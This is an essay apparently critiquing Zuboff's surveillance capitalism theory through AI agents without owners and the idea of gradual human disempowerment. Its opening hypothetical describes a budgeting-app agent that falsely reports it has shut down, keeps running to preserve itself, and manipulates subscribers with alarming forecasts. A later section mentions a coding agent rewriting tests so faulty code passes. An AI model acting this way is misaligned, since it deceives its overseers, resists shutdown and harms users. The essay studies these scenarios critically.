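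### A budgeting app with no owner

In a hypothetical case, four friends run a company that sells a budgeting app for five dollars a month. Their AI agent answers subscribers' questions, buys advertisements, and uses the subscription money to rent its computing from a cloud provider. When the friends give up the business, they tell the agent to refund everyone and shut down. It reports that it has done so, and they dissolve the company.

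The agent keeps running because its training left it with a tendency to stay in operation that nobody wanted or noticed. It still has to pay the rent, and its records show that subscribers who worry about money cancel less often, so it begins sending subscribers alarming forecasts of their finances. The money left after rent accumulates in an account that nobody opens.

A real bank would probably freeze the account of a dissolved company, and a real cloud provider might ask questions. Still, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect in *Gradual Disempowerment* that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that agents can hire people to carry out tasks, although the agents have no legal personhood or liability. The budgeting agent could pay a freelancer to write its advertisements, and the freelancer would assume that a company was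 behind them.

### Finding a beneficiary after all

Several parties gain from the budgeting agent. The cloud provider collects rent, the freelancer earns a fee, and the Crown might have a claim on part of the balance, because under English law it receives whatever a dissolved company still owned. But nobody would call the Crown the agent's puppet master. If any gain were enough to make someone a beneficiary, almost every event would have one, including a burst pipe, which brings work to plumbers.

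A surveillance capitalist profits because people do what the system steers them to do, and keeps the system running for that reason. The cloud provider meets only the first condition, because frightened subscribers pay its rent. If its managers learned what the agent was doing and kept collecting the rent, the provider would meet the second condition too, and Zuboff's theory would apply to them. Until then, some people gain from what the agent does, but it serves nobody's goal.

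Another candidate is the agent itself. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) infers AI systems' preferences from their behavior, without claiming that the systems have any inner life. By that standard, the budgeting agent has a goal, and the subscribers serve that goal. Accepting this answer would create serious problems for Zuboff's theory. The technology she treats as a puppet would be in control, and she would be demanding an account from something that can't give one. The agent's behavior also doesn't show that running longer is good for it in the way that profit is good for a shareholder.

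The beneficiaries of an AI system are usually easy to identify. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) predicts that most agents will act as proxies for the people or groups they represent. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) applies Zuboff's theory to chatbots and traces the money from consumers and investors back to the companies' owners. Both plausibly describe what most AI systems are for, but the objection concerns the exceptions, agents whose goals benefit nobody.

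### Dropping the beneficiary

Zuboff could instead count any apparatus that watches people and steers them as instrumentarian power. But then she would have to condemn the clinic's bracelet that reminds a patient to take her pills. She could avoid that by using her existing idea of the "decision rights" people hold over their own experience, and calling power instrumentarian only when it steers people through instruments in ways that bypass those rights. The patient agreed to the bracelet and can take it off, whereas the subscribers do not know that the app is frightening them to keep their money.

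This is a good definition of the wrong the subscribers suffer, and it doesn't require anyone to profit. But it leaves out the competition to sell predictions, so it doesn't explain why such power exists or grows. It would also cover a health ministry that secretly nudged people to eat less salt. Zuboff might condemn the ministry, but she could no longer say she was describing a form of capitalism.

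### Keeping the theory for firms

The remaining choice is to accept the conclusion and limit the theory to power that grows out of the trade in predictions. Other theories would then have to explain agents without owners. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes one candidate, Bales's account of three ways AI could disempower people. In *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what is worth having. In *disenfranchisement*, they play the main part in deciding humanity's future. None of these requires a person to benefit, and the budgeting agent dominates its subscribers in a small way.

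It is hard to draw a line between the agents Zuboff's theory covers and those it doesn't. The theory stops applying to the app on the day the friends dissolve their company, even though nothing changes for the subscribers. The agent also inherits its customers, its records and its skill at keeping people subscribed from a business that wanted them for profit. Zuboff can explain why those things exist but not why the agent still uses them.

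This seems a smaller loss than the others. Zuboff never claimed that instrumentarian power was the only kind of power over behavior, and she carefully distinguished it from totalitarian power. Her theory of how firms came to steer people could still hold if something else took over their equipment.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias face a similar choice with data colonialism, their idea that taking human life as data resembles the colonial taking of land and resources. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists it beside surveillance capitalism among the harms that rules for AI agents should limit. The comparison also implies a beneficiary, because colonizers took for their own gain. But the wrong it describes lies more in the taking than in the steering, and land remains taken after the company that seized it has failed. Data colonialism could therefore describe how the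 app got its records, if it took them improperly, but not what an ownerless agent does with them.

### Two bans and two agents

Zuboff holds that democracies may outlaw surveillance capitalism. Her analysis implies a ban on extraction, which is the taking of people's experience as data without their real consent, and a ban on markets in predictions of what people will do.

The budgeting agent sells no predictions, so abolishing markets in predictions would not make its conduct illegal. The ban might still harm it indirectly, because the agent finds new subscribers through targeted advertisements. Without those advertisements, its income would shrink as old subscribers left, until it could no longer pay the rent.

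The ban on extraction fits the case badly for a different reason. A budgeting app needs to know what its users earn and spend, and they willingly tell it. The agent needs little more than that to frighten them. A rule would have to cover what happens to data after people give it for a good purpose, which is close to Zuboff's original complaint about Google's reuse of its search logs.

Even a well-drafted rule would leave nobody to punish, since the company no longer exists. A regulator would get further by ordering the cloud provider to stop renting to the agent and the bank to close its account. Legislators could also require such companies to check that a customer still has a person or an operating firm behind it. These measures would work against any ownerless agent, whether or not it collected personal data.

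An agent that cheats on a test violates neither ban. If a coding agent can't make a program work, it might rewrite the tests until the faulty program passes. It has taken nobody's experience and sold no prediction, and the person it deceives is the developer who set the task. A ban on taking text without permission might leave companies with fewer or weaker models, but an agent trained only on licensed text could still learn to cheat, because training would reward it for passing. The useful remedies concern training and supervision, such as the change in training instructions that worked in Anthropic's experiments.

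Zuboff could reply that profit explains why a company releases such an agent before fixing it. That may often be true, but a university or government laboratory that trained a model the same way would have the same problem.

### How societies could drift

An ownerless agent is a single system with a goal that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues describe a larger danger, in which people lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if every AI system does what someone asked. They call this *gradual disempowerment*, in contrast to the sudden takeover that most writers on AI risk imagine.

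They begin by asking why large institutions serve people as well as they do. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because institutions cannot run without them. The second influence, in their view, matters more and is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

Their example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas produce it mostly for their own gain, and the result suits the drinker because she has money to spend. She has that money because she can do useful work. Wages make up around 60 percent of American economic output and have done so for over a century, while consumer spending makes up around 70 percent. If AI systems did most of the work more cheaply, wages would fall, and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Firms that insisted on close human oversight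 would lose to those that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would speed up the change.

Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful belief could be. That limit weakens once machines also write, select and read much of what circulates.

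Kulveit and colleagues give a small, real example. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an unstable, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users shared the conversations, which then entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. No one gained from the personality's survival in those models, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it.

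States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, so rulers have to keep enough of them content to go on doing so. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that got its income from taxes on AI companies and policed its citizens with AI systems would lose both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

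These institutions can correct one another, but they can also pass a problem on to one another. If AI takes people's wages, the obvious remedy is for governments to tax AI and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where the economy or the state is going. In *absolute* disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities such as land and energy because AI systems can outbid them.

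None of this requires a plot by AI systems or people. Many would benefit along the way, including companies that lobby against regulation and states that use AI to get ahead of their rivals. Zuboff could describe many of these steps as serving someone's goals, but she could not find anyone whose goal is the overall result.

### Whether anyone would be in charge

One objection is that people would own the AI systems. They could live on the returns and have AI advisers look after their interests. Unless the systems disobeyed them, people as a whole would lose no power to machines, though some would lose power to the owners of the most valuable companies. If this is right, gradual disempowerment has beneficiaries, and Zuboff's theory describes it better than the paper does.

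Ownership may protect people less than this assumes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Nominal authority can also become empty. British laws still require the monarch's assent, but the monarch does not decide what they contain. Monarchs did not lose their power by drift alone, though. Charles I's opponents had clear aims when they defeated him in a civil war and executed him.

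Another objection is that giving up control might be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes people as selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and suggests that AI systems with good aims could manage many problems better and even increase our effective control. It also raises the question of whether societies could deal with the problems as they arise. They could if the harm became clear while people still had the means to resist, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become clear too late. The early stages may look like prosperity, and by the time the losses are plain, strikes and tax revolts may no longer put pressure on anyone.

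Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes an objection close to Zuboff's attack on inevitabilism. He calls the account technologically deterministic because its feedback loops only make things worse and its society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He recalls the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and notes that today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organize. Hollywood's writers made AI an issue in their 2023 strike. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which makes one global slide less likely.

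Jedlička is right that the paper says little about conflict, and conflict is where new authors would appear. But Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that the outcome is inevitable. They say that intervention is still possible, and they propose ways to measure human influence, limits on what AI may own or decide, and stronger democratic procedures. They also say that resistance might fail later on, because a state with AI police could stop unrest before it spread. The Luddites are a doubtful precedent for Jedlička, since he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. His criticism is best taken as a reason to resist early.

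### Later work and a model of leverage

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) extends the idea by studying how people already give up judgment in conversations with language models. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI agents alone. If these teams win work because they are faster, but their output reflects people's values less well, the drift could begin while people still hold the jobs.

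*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values by which they govern everything else. As proof, it says that recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and shifted elections, which is more than the evidence supports. In a 2023 study, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election and found no significant change in their political attitudes. An experiment on one election cannot rule out slower effects, but it does not show the large ones that the argument needs.

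*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would apply to an AI system regardless of who started it or why, which suits a danger that no one intends. It would also make citizens depend on the state in just the way that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

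Mohseni gives the most exact version of the underlying idea. He treats humanity and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. The AI can produce only part of its full output without people, and the more it can produce alone, the less it will give up to keep them working. People need a certain share to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to match their old standard of living, and suppose that a quarter is also enough to keep them working. If the AI cares nothing for people and they cannot harm it, the model gives these results:

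| Output the AI could produce without people | Most it would give up to keep them | Share people need | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 25% | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 25% | No |

The deal disappears once the AI can produce 75 percent of its output alone. If it could produce everything alone, people could bargain for their share only if they were able to destroy more than a quarter of its full output. Otherwise they would have to rely on the AI caring about them.

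Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AI will become this independent, and notes that new kinds of work for people may keep appearing. The model shows that people can reach a peaceful agreement that both sides prefer to conflict and still end up worse off than before AI existed.

### Zuboff's organic reciprocities

Part of Zuboff's own theory describes a similar mechanism, which nobody has to author or plan. She argues that earlier capitalism, for all its violence, depended on "organic reciprocities" with the population, symbolized by Henry Ford's five-dollar day, because firms needed people as workers and customers. Surveillance capitalists lack these ties, since they sell to other businesses and employ few people, and she thinks this independence makes their indifference possible.

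Zuboff notes that General Motors had about eight times as many employees in 1965 as Google and Facebook ever had combined up to 2016, and that even during the Great Depression it employed more people than either company did at its peak market value. The gap has since narrowed, but Google's parent, Alphabet, still had only a quarter of General Motors' 1965 workforce at the end of 2024, with about 183,000 employees.

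Zuboff connects these numbers to democracy by citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites in nineteenth-century Britain gave way to popular demands partly because crushing them would have destroyed the gains from industry. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about states in general, six years after Zuboff made it about one kind of firm.

Zuboff overstates how little the firms she studied need people. Advertisers pay Google because they hope to sell things to people, so Google needs consumers indirectly, and it needs users to supply the data. The difference from Ford is that users find it hard to turn this need into leverage. Chatbot companies need people more directly, since many users pay them. Feldman and colleagues describe the whole population as "both resource and customer", though they expect users to find it hard to refuse a tool their work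 requires.

Firms run by agents could fall on either side of this line. The budgeting agent has no staff beyond occasional freelancers, but depends entirely on its subscribers. If they all canceled, it would run out of money and stop, so a boycott would work better against it than against Google. It harms them anyway, because they do not know they have a reason to leave. Reciprocity protects people only when they can see what the other side is doing and respond together.

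Agent-run firms that traded mainly with one another would be much further from human control. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's scenario of a "production web", in which automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies because the deals close faster. Once these companies could buy and sell everything they needed among themselves, they would not need people as workers or customers. Zuboff's claim about missing reciprocities would apply to them more fully than to Google, whether or not a person owned them.

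A human owner might still restrain a single firm. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents called an "A-corp", notes that owners would not want their assets spent on an AI's private goal. The budgeting agent has no such owner. The paper responds to the worry that A-corps would speed up disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

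Zuboff's history makes that answer less reassuring, since in her account ordinary people gained political power partly because the economy needed them. People can keep their rights after that need ends, as retired people keep their votes and pensions. But retired people rely on officials, judges and soldiers who are themselves human and expect to grow old.
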